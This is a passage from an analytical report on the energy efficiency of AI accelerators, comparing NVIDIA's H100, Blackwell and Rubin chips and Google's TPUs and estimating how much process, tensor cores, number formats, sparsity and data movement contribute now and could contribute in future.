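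Patel and colleagues found larger gains than NVIDIA's. At 116 tokens per second per user, a GB300 in FP4 delivered up to 100 times the performance of an H100 in FP8, even though the H100 had the full set of serving optimizations. With both chips in FP8, the gain was up to 65 times, so the number format accounts for a factor of about 1.5. Most of the rest has little to do with the energy of an operation, since the rated energy per operation fell only 3.8-fold from the H100's dense FP8 to the GB300's dense FP4.

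The gain is also much smaller at ordinary speeds. Blackwell's advantage over the H100 in tokens per dollar was 9.7-fold at 40 tokens per second per user and 65-fold at 116. The H100 can reach the higher speed only with very small batches, so each pass through the weights serves few users.

The result also depends on the model. In July 2026, NVIDIA's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* gave gains for the GB300 over Hopper of up to 25-fold on DeepSeek V4 Pro, 20-fold on GLM5.1 and 10-fold on Kimi K2.6. A month later, NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* gave a gain of up to 15-fold for the same hardware on DeepSeek V4 Pro in long coding sessions.

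Specifications were a poor guide to results, even between closely related products. On paper, the GB300 has the same bandwidth and FP8 rate as the GB200 and 1.5 times the FP4 rate. Patel and colleagues measured up to 1.5 times the GB200's performance in FP8 but only 1.1 times in FP4. They suspect immature software.

### Blackwell to Rubin

CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out NVIDIA GPUs, published the first measurement of Rubin's tenfold gain in July 2026, after NVIDIA had announced it. The Rubin and GB200 racks both ran DeepSeek R1 in NVFP4, with speculative decoding and separate GPUs for reading prompts and writing replies. At matched speeds, Rubin produced up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt.

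Ibarra and colleagues traced the GB200 curve in that comparison to 2025 software. They rescaled their own July 2026 results to CoreWeave's method, which counts only output tokens but includes the power of the GPUs that process the prompts.

| Speed per user (tokens per second) | Rubin's gain over GB300, July 2026 software | Rubin's gain over GB200, 2025 software |
|---|---|---|
| Low speeds | About 2 | Under 3 |
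| 150 | Between 2 and 4 | About 10 |
| 200 | About 4 | About 6 |
| 300 | 5.4 | GB200 can't reach this speed |

The 5.4 figure is less impressive than it looks, because 300 tokens per second is the highest speed the GB300 can reach. Ibarra and colleagues consider the 2025 baseline fair in one sense, because Rubin's own software is new and should improve. But the middle column is the better guide for a buyer choosing between the two systems in 2026. CoreWeave also ran its tests on a pre-production rack, and SemiAnalysis had not verified them.

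Software can change these numbers as much as a new chip does. SiliconANGLE reports that optimizations raised the GB200's throughput per megawatt more than fourfold in three months. NVIDIA claims a gain of up to fivefold in one month on DeepSeek V4. Patel and colleagues found that turning on speculative decoding at 150 tokens per second per user cut the GB300's cost per million tokens 21-fold, from $2.35 to $0.11.

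Cooling plays a smaller part. NVIDIA says that a data center full of Blackwell systems draws 1.25 watts for every watt that reaches the computers, and one full of Rubin systems draws 1.1 watts. Including this difference multiplies Rubin's efficiency gain over Blackwell by 1.14. Ibarra and colleagues assumed the same overhead for both, because most data centers have to accommodate several kinds of machine.

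Tests that keep the chips busy show gains much closer to the specifications. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* gives Rubin's performance as 2.5 to 3.7 times the GB300's, a figure from NVIDIA, and notes that Rubin also draws much more power. Per rated watt, the gain is 1.5 to 2.3 times, close to the improvements of 1.4 times in FP4 arithmetic and 1.7 times in memory bandwidth.

Training shows the smallest gain. Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, reports that Vera Rubin reached up to twice the training performance and more than ten times the throughput per watt for AI agents in the November 2026 round of MLPerf. The Russian-language ServerNews article *Платформа NVIDIA Vera Rubin обошла конкурентов во всех тестах MLPerf Training v6.1* says that the twofold gain is per GPU relative to the GB300, and that the agent results on Kimi K3 are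 preliminary. Twice the performance per GPU works out to only 1.2 times the training work per rated watt.

Training processes many tokens at once, so it reuses each weight heavily and its efficiency depends mostly on arithmetic. An agent's model generates tokens one after another and reads a long, growing cache for each one. The energy efficiency per token of the same two chips can therefore differ by a factor of 1.2 in training and 10 in running an agent, even though each chip's energy per operation is the same in both tasks.

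SemiAnalysis's later results for coding agents vary even more widely. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Rises Premarket* reports that Rubin delivered up to 67 times the GB300's throughput per dollar at 170 tokens per second per user. In SemiAnalysis's model, Rubin earns 39 percent more revenue per gigawatt than the GB300's strongest configuration.

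## How the shares change with the method of counting

Energy per token depends on batch sizes, networks and software, so it is a poor guide to what each hardware change contributed. Rated energy per operation is easier to divide. Using the datasheets, one can start from the K20X, change one thing at a time until the chip is an H100, and record the gain at each step. However, the steps can be taken in several orders, and each change's share of the gain depends on the order. The share credited to number formats can range from none to almost half.

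### From the K20X to the H100 in four steps

The K20X does 3.94 trillion FP32 operations per second at 235 W. The H100 does 67 trillion at 700 W in FP32 on its ordinary cores, or 5.7 times as much per watt. Moving the work to the H100's tensor cores means switching to TF32, which has FP32's range and FP16's precision. NVIDIA lists 989 trillion TF32 operations per second with sparsity, or 494.5 trillion without it, and the lower figure is 7.4 times the ordinary cores' FP32 rate. FP8 on the tensor cores is four times as fast as TF32, and counting skipped zeros as operations doubles the FP8 figure.

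| Step | Gain per watt | Log share | Nearest entry in Dally's list | Its log share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K20X to H100, ordinary FP32 | 5.7 | 30% | Process, 2.5 | 13% |
| Ordinary FP32 to TF32 on tensor cores | 7.4 | 34% | Complex instructions, 12.5 | 37% |
| TF32 to FP8 | 4 | 24% | Number representation, 16 | 40% |
| Dense to sparse | 2 | 12% | Sparsity, 2 | 10% |
| Product | 338 | | 1,000 | |

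The two lists agree fairly well on tensor cores and sparsity but disagree on the rest. Their shares for number formats differ by 16 percentage points, again because Dally counted the energy of a multiplication rather than throughput.

The tensor-core step also includes some of the format gain, because TF32 multiplies far fewer bits than FP32. Isolating the effect of the matrix instruction requires a tensor core that works at full precision. The H100's tensor cores do so for FP64, the 64-bit format, and reach 67 trillion operations per second, compared with 34 trillion on the ordinary cores. The matrix instruction therefore doubles throughput when the format stays the same.

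Rubin is a second data point. Wccftech's copy of NVIDIA's specifications lists 400 trillion FP32 operations per second for matrix multiplication, presumably on the tensor cores. That is 3.1 times Rubin's ordinary FP32 rate but only a fifth of its TF32 rate.

If FP32 on the H100's tensor cores would have gained the same factor of 2 as FP64, the factor of 7.4 splits into 2 from the matrix instruction and 3.7 from the shorter fraction. Number formats then account for a factor of 3.7 × 4 = 14.8, which is close to Dally's 16, though it is derived from throughput. Tensor cores account for only 12 percent of the gain under this assumption.

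Using rated power distorts the shares in a different way, because a program that runs only on the ordinary cores may draw much less than 700 W. If it drew 400 W, the first step would be a factor of 10 and the tensor-core step a factor of 4.2. The total would stay at 338, but about ten percentage points would move from the tensor cores' share to the first step's.

The published figures for the ordinary cores and the tensor cores are also based on different clock speeds. The H100 has 16,896 ordinary cores, each doing two FP32 operations per cycle, so 67 trillion operations per second implies a clock of 1.98 GHz. The tensor-core figures are based on 1.83 GHz. At equal clocks, the tensor cores would do eight times as many TF32 operations as the ordinary cores do in FP32, rather than 7.4 times as many.

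Both are boost clocks. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that a GPU can hold a boost clock only for a limited time before it exceeds its rated power (TDP), and they cite a textbook estimate that TDP is about two thirds of a chip's highest draw. NVIDIA's board specification for the K20X gives a single core clock, 732 MHz, so the comparison probably favors the H100 slightly.

The first step is the hardest to interpret, because it mixes better transistors with better design. If process contributed Dally's factor of 2.5, a factor of 2.3 is left for improvements in the ordinary cores, the memory and everything else on the board. If it contributed the 10.6 that TSMC's power figures imply, the remainder is 0.54, and the H100's ordinary cores use their transistors only about half as well as the K20X's did. (Some of that shortfall is the 700 W problem again.)

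### The same gain in other orders

The chain above uses the gain from tensor cores measured on the H100, five years after NVIDIA introduced them. The gain can also be measured on the V100, the first chip to have them. In the chip database of Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, the V100's ordinary cores do 31 trillion FP16 operations per second and its tensor cores do 125 trillion, or 4 times as many. Using this factor for tensor cores leaves 338 / (4 × 4 × 2), or 10.6, for progress from one chip generation to the next, which then includes the later growth of the tensor cores.

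The count can also start with the number format. The K20X has no FP16 or FP8 hardware and has to process shorter numbers in its FP32 units, so switching to FP8 gains nothing and number formats get no share of the improvement. The next step could be the H100's ordinary cores, which can process FP8 data in FP16 because every FP8 value is also an FP16 value. They do about 134 trillion operations per second, 11.4 times as many per watt as the K20X. The tensor cores then contribute a factor of 14.8, which includes the gain from their FP8 hardware.

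| Method of counting | Newer chip | Tensor cores | Number formats | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain per watt, in the order above | 30% | 34% | 24% | 12% |
| Same order, throughput instead of gain per watt | 41% | 29% | 20% | 10% |
| Ordinary H100 cores draw 400 W | 40% | 25% | 24% | 12% |
| Tensor cores gain only 2 at full precision | 30% | 12% | 46% | 12% |
| Tensor cores measured on the V100 | 40% | 24% | 24% | 12% |
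| Number format changed first | 42% | 46% | 0% | 12% |

One row adds up to 101 because of rounding. Every row compares the same two chips. The row that changes the format first is somewhat unrealistic as history, since nobody would have moved a K20X to FP8, but it is still valid because it shows that short formats bring no benefit without hardware built for them. The V100 row follows the order in which NVIDIA introduced the changes, which is a reason to prefer it for questions about the past.

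There is no row that puts tensor cores first, on the K20X itself, because NVIDIA never made such a chip.

### Blackwell and Rubin

Adding later chips to the chain shrinks the first step, which should never happen to a measure of transistor progress. The table uses dense figures. The B300's rates come from Epoch AI's database and from Del Sozzo and colleagues, who put its rated power at 1,100 W. Rubin's rates come from NVIDIA's specifications, and its power figure is 2,300 W, for its fastest setting.

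| Step (dense) | H100, 2022 | B300, 2025 | Rubin, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the K20X, ordinary FP32 | 5.7 (34%) | 4.3 (22%) | 3.4 (18%) |
| Ordinary FP32 to TF32 on tensor cores | 7.4 (39%) | 15 (41%) | 15.4 (40%) |
| TF32 to the shortest format | 4 (27%) | 12 (37%) | 17.5 (42%) |
| Product | 169 | 760 | 909 |

Rubin has smaller transistors than the H100, but its ordinary FP32 units do 41 percent fewer operations per rated watt. This is because NVIDIA no longer devotes much silicon to those units, while the power rating covers the whole chip. The first step therefore mostly reflects how much of the chip NVIDIA still uses for ordinary arithmetic, and its share is almost useless for judging the effect of the manufacturing process.

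Something similar is now happening to FP16. Rubin does 4,000 trillion operations per second in FP16 and 17,500 trillion in FP8, or 4.4 times as many. Halving the bits used to only double the rate. Per rated watt, dense FP16 on tensor cores rose from 1.4 TOPS/W on the H100 to 2.3 on the B300, then fell to 1.7 on Rubin. Rubin only ties the GB300, which has a higher rating of 1,400 W. NVIDIA's latest generation therefore shows no efficiency gain in FP16, but a gain of 1.2 to 1.4 times in FP4, depending on whether it is compared with the B300 or the GB300.

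One way around this is to count bits instead of operations. US export regulators multiply a chip's dense operations per second by the number of bits in the format and call the result total processing performance. If halving the bits doubles the speed, the result is the same in either format. Epoch AI uses this measure to track performance per dollar, and finds that the GB300 has roughly 200 times the performance of the 2016 P100.

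By this measure, the gain per watt from the K20X to the H100 is 42-fold instead of 169-fold, and the gain to Rubin is 114-fold instead of 909-fold. Counting by the square of the bits, which is how the energy of a multiplication scales, would cut the H100's gain to about 10.5-fold. Each method is defensible, depending on whether the buyer cares about answers, data moved or digits multiplied.

### Transistors as the baseline

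Dally starts from the design changes and gives process whatever performance per watt the transistors brought. Two computer engineers at Princeton went the other way. Fuchs and Wentzlaff, in *The Accelerator Wall* (2019), first estimated what a chip's transistors and power budget should deliver, and credited design only with what was left over. They call the remainder the chip specialization return, or CSR:

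CSR = measured gain / gain expected from the physical chip.

If a new GPU renders six times as many frames of a game per joule as an old one, and its transistors alone should have given a fivefold gain, its CSR relative to the old GPU is 6/5, or 1.2.

The expected gain comes from a model that Fuchs and Wentzlaff fitted to the datasheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs. Its inputs are a chip's process node, die area or transistor count, clock speed and TDP. Where a maker doesn't publish the transistor count, the model estimates it as 4.99 billion × (area / node²)^0.877, with the area in square millimeters and the node in nanometers. The formula gives 104 billion transistors for an 800 square millimeter die at 5 nm. The H100, released three years after the model, has 80 billion. The exponent is below 1 because designers fill large chips less completely than small ones.

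Power then limits how many of those transistors can work at once. For each group of nodes, a second curve gives the number of active transistors multiplied by the clock speed that a given TDP allows. The limit has a large effect on new nodes. In the model, an 800 square millimeter chip at 5 nm could do about 1,000 times the work of a 25 square millimeter chip at 45 nm without a power limit, but only about 300 times at 800 W.

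Fuchs and Wentzlaff applied this to 24 popular games, using published frame rates from GPUs released between 2011 and 2017. They show five results in detail, each covering more than 20 GPUs.

| Game and test | Gain in frames per joule | CSR | Transistors' log share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Crysis 3*, full HD | 4.71 | 1.27 | 85% |
| *Battlefield 4*, full HD | 5.24 | 0.99 | 101% |
| *Battlefield 4*, higher resolution | 5.63 | 1.22 | 88% |
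| *GTA V*, full HD | 6.03 | 1.20 | 90% |
| *GTA V*, full HD, slowest frames | 7.50 | 1.47 | 81% |

Energy efficiency rose about five- to sevenfold, and almost none of that came from design. The same holds over a longer period. From the 65 nm generation to the 16 nm one, frame rates rose 13- to 16-fold, while the average chip specialization return (CSR) stayed between 1.0 and 1.6. Fuchs and Wentzlaff compared generations that reviewers had never tested on the same games by linking them through generations in between, averaging the ratios for the games that each linked pair shared. The first design on a new node tended to have a lower CSR than the last design on the old one, and CSR then recovered as engineers got used to the node.

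Transistors' share is 81 to 101 percent here and 13 percent in Dally's list. The difference has several causes, even though the chips come from the same company's product lines in overlapping years (the games data also include other makers).

The model counts the whole transistor budget as physical, so it attributes to transistors the gains from fitting extra cores on a die at a new node, while Dally attributes them to design. Games also kept needing the same kind of arithmetic, and using fewer bits doesn't count as a gain when performance is measured by frame rate, so the source of Dally's largest factor was missing. Graphics was a mature field, and GPU designers had been finding the good ideas for well over a decade. The data end in 2017, the year tensor cores arrived.

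Applying the same model to the K20X and the H100 gives a rough idea of how much each source of the gains matters. The K20X has 7 billion transistors at 0.732 GHz, or 5.1 billion transistor-gigahertz, slightly below the 5.9 billion that its power curve allows. The H100 has 80 billion at 1.83 GHz, or 146 billion transistor-gigahertz, but the model's curve for the newest nodes allows only 30 billion at 700 W. The expected gain is therefore 30 / 5.1 = 5.8 times in throughput and about 2 times in throughput per watt.

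The model that attributes nearly all of the gain in games to transistors attributes a factor of 2 per watt to them on AI arithmetic, less than Dally's 2.5. The dense gain of 169 has a CSR of about 86. The transistors' share depends much more on the workload than on how process is defined.

The power curve is the weak point because its 5 nm value was a projection. The H100 has five times as many transistor-gigahertz as the curve allows, so either most of its transistors are idle at any moment or the projection was too pessimistic. Counting all the transistors instead gives an expected gain per watt of 9.6 and a CSR of 18. The two counts put the transistors' log share between 13 and 44 percent. Even the full count includes transistors that are never used, because NVIDIA sells the H100 with 8 percent of the chip's ordinary cores switched off so that it can use chips with small defects. By the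 same two counts, the H100's ordinary FP32 arithmetic has a CSR between 0.6 and 2.9, a range that includes the CSRs of all the games.

The other cases in *The Accelerator Wall* also fit the idea that gains from design come early and then stop. Specialized chips for mining Bitcoin improved 510-fold in speed per unit of area across generations. Transistors account for a factor of 307, leaving a CSR of 1.7. The large one-time gain came when miners moved from general-purpose processors to specialized chips. Among video decoding chips, the best had 34 times the energy efficiency of the oldest, with a CSR below 1.

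Neural networks were the exception. Fuchs and Wentzlaff studied published designs for FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. Efficiency rose 14-fold for the image classifier AlexNet, across designs on just two nodes, 28 and 20 nm, and sevenfold for the larger VGG-16. CSR improved up to sixfold. Fuchs and Wentzlaff attributed this to researchers still finding better algorithms in a young field, and expected the improvement to level off.

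This may already be happening with NVIDIA's own chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*, Rubin has 336 billion transistors, 4.2 times as many as the H100. Its clock is 1.3 times as fast and its dense FP8 throughput is 8.8 times as high, so each transistor does 1.6 times as many FP8 operations per cycle. On a log scale, extra transistors account for 66 percent of the rise in throughput, the faster clock for 12 percent and better use of each transistor for 22 percent. From the K20X to the H100, better use accounted for 46 percent. Some of Rubin's extra transistors come from its second die rather than a better process, and the split covers throughput, not energy. Still, it is much closer to the split for games than the previous decade's was.

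### Trends in a fixed format

Two research groups fit a curve to many chips instead of picking a first and last one. Del Sozzo and colleagues at MIT assume that each quantity grows as αe^(βt), where t is the year, and estimate β from the logarithms of the datasheet values, which gives a yearly growth of e^β − 1. Their 102 data-center GPUs range from the 171 W C870 of 2007 to the B300. They use dense peak rates and TDP, fit each number format separately, and take the rates of tensor cores instead of ordinary cores for chips that have them.

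Multiplying the datasheet gains from the K20X to dense FP16 on the H100 gives 5.7 × 7.4 × 2, or 84-fold in ten years. That is 56 percent a year, close to the 55 percent in the MIT trend for FP16 throughput per watt among the fastest GPUs. The MIT trend therefore includes newer chips, tensor cores and one halving of the format, but not FP8 or sparsity.

Epoch AI gets a much lower figure. Its *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports that efficiency doubles every two years. The latest version, *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, again gives roughly 40 percent a year but puts the doubling time at about 2.7 years. These figures are inconsistent, because growth of 40 percent a year means doubling in 2.1 years, while doubling in 2.7 years means growth of only 29 percent. The page's example, in which the B200 of 2024 does about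 three times as much per watt as the A100 of 2020, works out to 32 percent a year, which is closer to the slower rate. Over ten years, efficiency would rise 29-fold at the faster rate, 13-fold at the slower one, and 82-fold on the MIT trend.

Part of the difference comes from which chips each group counted. Epoch AI's database covers more than 180 accelerators from many makers, including cards for gaming PCs, whereas Del Sozzo and colleagues at MIT included only the data-center GPUs that most AI companies use. The larger part probably comes from how they treat tensor cores. Epoch AI tracks FP16 on ordinary cores and FP16 on tensor cores as separate series, so the jump from one to the other raises neither trend line. The MIT group put both on one line, reasoning that the two kinds of core compete for the same space on the chip.

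A few chips from Epoch AI's own table are enough to reproduce the disagreement, in throughput:

| What counts as FP16 | Chips compared | Trillion operations per second | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cores only | P100 (2016) and H100 (2022) | 21 and 134 | 36% |
| Tensor cores only | V100 (2017) and B300 (2025) | 125 and 2,500 | 45% |
| Whichever is faster | P100 (2016) and B300 (2025) | 21 and 2,500 | 70% |

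Epoch AI's published trend for FP16 throughput is 36 percent a year, and the MIT figure for the fastest GPUs is 69 percent. Both are valid. *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), an earlier Epoch AI study of 47 accelerators, counts the switch from FP32 to FP16 on tensor cores as a separate tenfold gain. That is between the V100's gain of about 8 times and the H100's gain of 15 times.

The MIT trend is the better measure of how much NVIDIA's GPUs improved at multiplying matrices, because buyers did get the gain from tensor cores. It is a worse description of recent years, because a curve fitted to 18 years spreads that one-time jump over all of them. From the H100 to the B300, dense FP16 efficiency rose 1.6-fold in three years, or 17 percent a year, and Rubin brought no further gain.

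Neither trend shows how much each cause contributed to the gain. The MIT group acknowledges this about its own figures, which measure the result of hardware changes but don't show which circuits produced it. To separate the causes, the group would need design details that chipmakers don't publish.

### Google's TPUs as a second case

NVIDIA's chips gained matrix units and short number formats over a decade. Google's TPUs had matrix units from the first generation, and its training TPUs had a 16-bit format from the start, so they are a fair test of how much the other factors contribute on their own.

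Although their designs differ, Google's early TPU and NVIDIA's H100 gained about the same factor from combining a matrix unit with a number format half as wide. In Epoch AI's table, the second TPU, from 2017, does 3 trillion FP32 operations per second and 45 trillion BF16 operations per second on its matrix units, a ratio of 15. On the H100, released five years later, going from ordinary FP32 to FP16 on tensor cores gives a ratio of 14.8.

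The first TPU is also a version of the missing row, a 28 nm chip with matrix units added. If its thirtyfold advantage over 28 nm GPUs is counted as the gain from specialization, that leaves a factor of 5.6 in the dense 169-fold gain for everything after it. Going through the H100 first gave similar factors, 5.7 for the newer chip and 30 for tensor cores and FP8 together. The match is partly luck, because Google measured real programs and the chain uses specifications. But it suggests that the split between specialization as a whole (about two thirds of the dense gain) and newer chips (about one third) changes less with the method of counting than the split between tensor cores and formats does.

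After that, the TPUs depart from the pattern. From the second TPU to Ironwood, performance per rated watt rose 15-fold with BF16 on both chips, or 40 percent a year. Progress should have been slow if it came mainly from formats and matrix units, because these TPUs already had them.

Better manufacturing processes explain some of the 15-fold gain from the second TPU, a 16 nm chip, to Ironwood. If Ironwood is a 5 nm chip, TSMC's power figures multiply to a 3.2-fold gain, which is 43 percent of the total on a log scale. If it is a 3 nm chip, they multiply to a 4.8-fold gain, or 58 percent. If Google used the better transistors for speed, as NVIDIA did, the gain from process is only 1.5-fold (15 percent) at 5 nm or 1.8-fold (21 percent) at 3 nm.

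Even at the high end, a factor of 3 is left over, with no new format or kind of unit to explain it. That is well above any CSR in the games data, and it supports the objection by Google's engineers that Moore's law did not supply most of the gain in their later chips. Larger matrix units probably account for part of the remainder. Another part may be due to the second TPU, Google's first training chip, which left a lot of room for improvement. It performed 45 trillion BF16 operations per second, little more than a third of the throughput of the V100, which came out the same year.

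## What each factor can still yield

Rubin uses 0.066 pJ per dense FP4 operation at its rated 2,300 W. It already has 4-bit arithmetic, large tensor cores and the newest stacked memory, so it is a good baseline for estimating the remaining gains. A successor built on the processes that TSMC plans for 2029 might use between an eighth and almost three quarters of Rubin's energy per operation.

### Transistors

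TSMC began volume production of its 2 nm process, N2, in 2025. The gate of its nanosheet transistors surrounds the channel on all sides, while a FinFET's gate covers three. TSMC says N2 uses 30 percent less power or runs 15 percent faster than its 3 nm process. TSMC's *Optimized for Mobile and AI* reports somewhat larger gains for N2P, a refined version. For data centers, the company then plans A16, which feeds power to the transistors from the back of the chip, and A12, which does the same on a smaller process.

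| Step | Less power at the same speed | Gain in efficiency | Or more speed at the same power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nm (N3E) to N2P | 36% | 1.56 | 18% |
| N2P to A16 | 15–20% | 1.18–1.25 | 8–10% |
| A16 to A12 (estimate) | 25–30% | 1.33–1.43 | 10–15% |
| Multiplied | 59–64% | 2.5–2.8 | 40–49% |

The last step is a guess, because TSMC has published no figures for A12. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* expects A12's benefit to be about the same as the one A14, its sister process for phones and general use, brings over N2. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, gave the A14 numbers in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). The dates are also uncertain. A16 has already slipped from 2026 to 2027, and A12 is due in 2029.

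Three more process steps give 2.5 to 2.8 times the work per watt if the designer takes lower power, or 1.4 to 1.5 times if the designer takes higher speed. NVIDIA's gain from 28 nm to 5 nm was close to what the higher-speed choice would give, and Rubin's clock is a quarter faster than Blackwell's, so the cautious value is 1.4.

The industry's 2022 roadmap, cited by Ho and colleagues, is another reason to doubt the high end. It projects that the spacing between transistor gates will shrink only from 48 nm to 38 nm by 2037 and that the supply voltage will fall from 0.7 to 0.6 volts. If wires shorten in proportion to the gate spacing, the energy to charge them falls by a factor of 48/38 × (0.7/0.6)², or 1.7, over eleven years.

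Density is also growing slowly. TSMC's whole-chip density gains multiply to about 1.5 over the three steps, whereas the transistor count rose elevenfold from the K20X to the H100. TSMC (2026) advertises an area saving of 6 percent for A13, a further variant of A14.

### Instruction overhead

Removing the remaining 11 percent of overhead would improve efficiency by a factor of only 1.12. But overhead's share of the energy could grow again as other parts improve. If a better number format halved all other energy use and the overhead stayed the same, overhead would make up 20 percent of the total, and efficiency would improve by a factor of 1.8 instead of 2.

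Tan Eng Chye, president of the National University of Singapore, raised this worry with Dally at the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* lecture. Dally answered that an instruction has to be complex enough to spread out its overhead and general enough that almost every program needs it. Matrix multiplication meets both conditions, and NVIDIA can keep enlarging the matrices, as it did on Rubin. Even holding overhead at its present share would be a success.

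### Formats below 4 bits

Going from 4 bits to 2 cuts the one-bit products in a multiplication from 16 to 4, but the chip still has to add up the results. Extending Horowitz's energies to lower bit widths by the same rule shows how much the addition matters. The storage column assumes that each group of 16 numbers keeps an 8-bit scale factor, as in NVFP4.

| Bits | Energy of one MAC with a 32-bit sum (pJ, at 45 nm) | Gain over 4 bits | Gain if the whole MAC shrinks like the multiplier | Bits stored per number | Gain in movement |
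|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.150 | | | 4.5 | |
| 2 | 0.113 | 1.3 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0.103 | 1.5 | 16 | 1.5 | 3 |

Real tensor cores fall somewhere between the two arithmetic columns. A factor of 2 is a reasonable optimistic estimate for the step to 2 bits, and it matches the usual doubling of specified throughput.

Quality is the harder problem. ParetoQ found that 2-bit models often beat 4-bit models that used the same memory, but the 2-bit models had twice as many weights. A 2-bit model of this kind needs twice as many multiply-accumulates, and the chip reads just as many bits. Based on the table, its arithmetic could take anywhere from half to one and a half times as much energy as the 4-bit model's. The buyer gets a better model, but not necessarily a lower electricity bill.

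In training, a further obstacle is that some layers need higher precision. NVIDIA kept about 15 percent of the network in BF16 in its 4-bit runs. Rubin's FP4 rate is 8.75 times its FP16 rate, so if BF16 runs at the FP16 rate, those layers would take about 60 percent of the arithmetic time. Doubling the speed of all the other layers with a 2-bit format would then make training only 1.24 times as fast. Moving the sensitive layers to FP8 would help a good deal more, if that doesn't hurt accuracy too much.

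Dally is more hopeful. He said in Singapore that formats can go "quite a bit less than four bits" and that he couldn't discuss some of the methods because they will appear in upcoming GPUs. One published method is the symbol table, in which the bits are a label for a value listed in a table. Dally and Song Han proposed this about a decade ago for pruned networks, whose weights cluster on either side of zero. Evenly spaced values would waste most of the labels, but training can move the table's values to where the weights are. Rubin's 3-bit labels for stored weights work on the same principle, though they reduce only memory traffic.

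### Logarithmic numbers

A logarithmic format stores only a sign and an exponent that can have a fractional part. With two bits after the binary point, neighboring values differ by a factor of 2^(1/4), or about 1.19. The maximum relative rounding error is the same for small and large numbers. Dally puts it at 9 percent, compared with 13 percent for a similar floating-point format and 33 percent for 4-bit integers.

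Multiplying two numbers stored as powers of two means adding their exponents. For example, 2^1.25 × 2^0.5 = 2^1.75, or 2.38 × 1.41 = 3.36. An adder for short exponents is much smaller than a multiplier.

Addition is the energy-intensive step, because 2^1.75 + 2^0.25 has no simple form in exponents. The chip must first convert both numbers to ordinary ones, and converting every product would cancel the energy savings. Dally's solution is to postpone the conversion. The chip keeps a running total for each possible fractional part of the exponent, here 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. For each product, it adds only the whole-number power of two to the matching total, using a bit shift.

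To add the products 2^1.75, 2^0.25, 2^2.75 and 2^3.25, the chip keeps one total for exponents ending in 3/4, which is 2 + 4 = 6, and another for those ending in 1/4, which is 1 + 8 = 9. It then multiplies the totals by 2^0.75 ≈ 1.68 and 2^0.25 ≈ 1.19 and adds the results: 6 × 1.68 + 9 × 1.19 ≈ 20.8. A sum of 100,000 products would need the same few multiplications at the end, so the conversion adds almost no work per product.

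Logarithmic numbers remove the multiplication but keep the addition. By Horowitz's figures, multiplication takes two thirds of the energy in an 8-bit MAC, so the gain could approach a factor of 3. In a 4-bit MAC it takes a third, so the gain could not exceed 1.5, even before counting the energy used by the circuits that steer each product to the right total. Logarithmic numbers therefore save the most energy at the bit widths that the industry is leaving. Dally himself says they haven't caught on because floating point is almost as good and people know it well. The smaller rounding error of logarithmic numbers might still help a 3-bit format reach the quality of a 4-bit one.

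### Sparsity

Future chips could skip more zeros. If a network still worked with only one weight in every four nonzero, the tensor core could do four times the nominal work. Each group of four 4-bit weights would take 6 bits to store instead of 16, because the chip would need only the nonzero weight and a 2-bit label for its position.

The savings from sparsity and short formats overlap. Four 2-bit weights take 8 bits. Keeping two of them, each with a 2-bit position label, also takes 8 bits, so the two-in-four pattern would save no memory traffic.

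It is hard to go beyond Rubin's attention feature, which skips zeros in the data. Dally described an NVIDIA research chip called SCNN that multiplied all the nonzero weights by all the nonzero data and then worked out where each product belonged. He called this "exactly the wrong thing to do". Multiplying two 4-bit numbers gives an 8-bit product, so the chip was scattering its longest numbers across memory.

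A cautious estimate is that sparsity will yield no gain, since the dense figure already describes most current use. An optimistic estimate is a gain of 1.5 times, if skipping halves the work in two thirds of the arithmetic without making the answers worse.

### Data movement

Dally's rule of thumb is that each step outward in the memory hierarchy takes ten times as much energy. At 45 nm, reading a 32-bit word takes 5 pJ from a small memory bank and 50 pJ from a memory spread over the whole chip. The extra 45 pJ go to sending the address out and bringing the data back. Going off the chip multiplies the energy by ten again. Ordering the computation so that data travels less, or moving the memory closer, reduces this energy.

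By the earlier estimate, Rubin's stacked memory would draw 700 to 1,250 W at full bandwidth, or 30 to 54 percent of the chip's rated power. According to SemiAnalysis, Samsung's HBM4 runs its interface at 0.75 volts, down from 1.1 volts in HBM3E. Switching energy scales with the square of voltage, so this change alone would cut the interface's switching energy by a factor of about 2.15. But the saving applies only to the interface, and Rubin already uses HBM4.

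The next step may be to stack memory directly on the processor. *ELMoE-3D* (2026) describes such a design for mixture-of-experts models and reports 4.4 times the energy efficiency of ordinary serving on a conventional accelerator, at batches of 1 to 16. The gain over the best earlier accelerator design was only 1.4-fold. Memory dominates energy use at small batches, so these tests favor a memory-centered chip. *RPU* (2026) proposes a stacked memory that gives up capacity to use less energy per bit.

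Placing memory beside the processor cut the energy per bit three- to fivefold compared with conventional main memory. If stacking memory on top of the processor cuts it by another factor of 4, and memory uses 54 percent of the power, the whole chip becomes 1.7 times as efficient. If memory uses 30 percent of the power and its energy per bit falls by only a quarter, the chip becomes 1.1 times as efficient.

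Links between racks should also improve. TSMC says an optical transmitter is twice as power-efficient inside the chip package as in a plug-in module on the circuit board. This reduces a data center's total energy use but barely changes the energy per operation on one GPU.

### Two totals

| Factor | Cautious | Optimistic | What the optimistic value assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | 1.4 | 2.8 | All of the gain goes to lower power, at Rubin's clock speed |
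| Instruction overhead | 1 | 1.12 | Overhead disappears |
| Number formats | 1 | 2 | 2-bit arithmetic with no loss of quality |
| Sparsity | 1 | 1.5 | Half the work vanishes in two thirds of the arithmetic |
| Data movement | 1.1 | 1.7 | Memory energy per bit falls fourfold |
| Product | 1.5 | 16 | |
| Same assumptions, applied part by part | 1.4 | 8 | |

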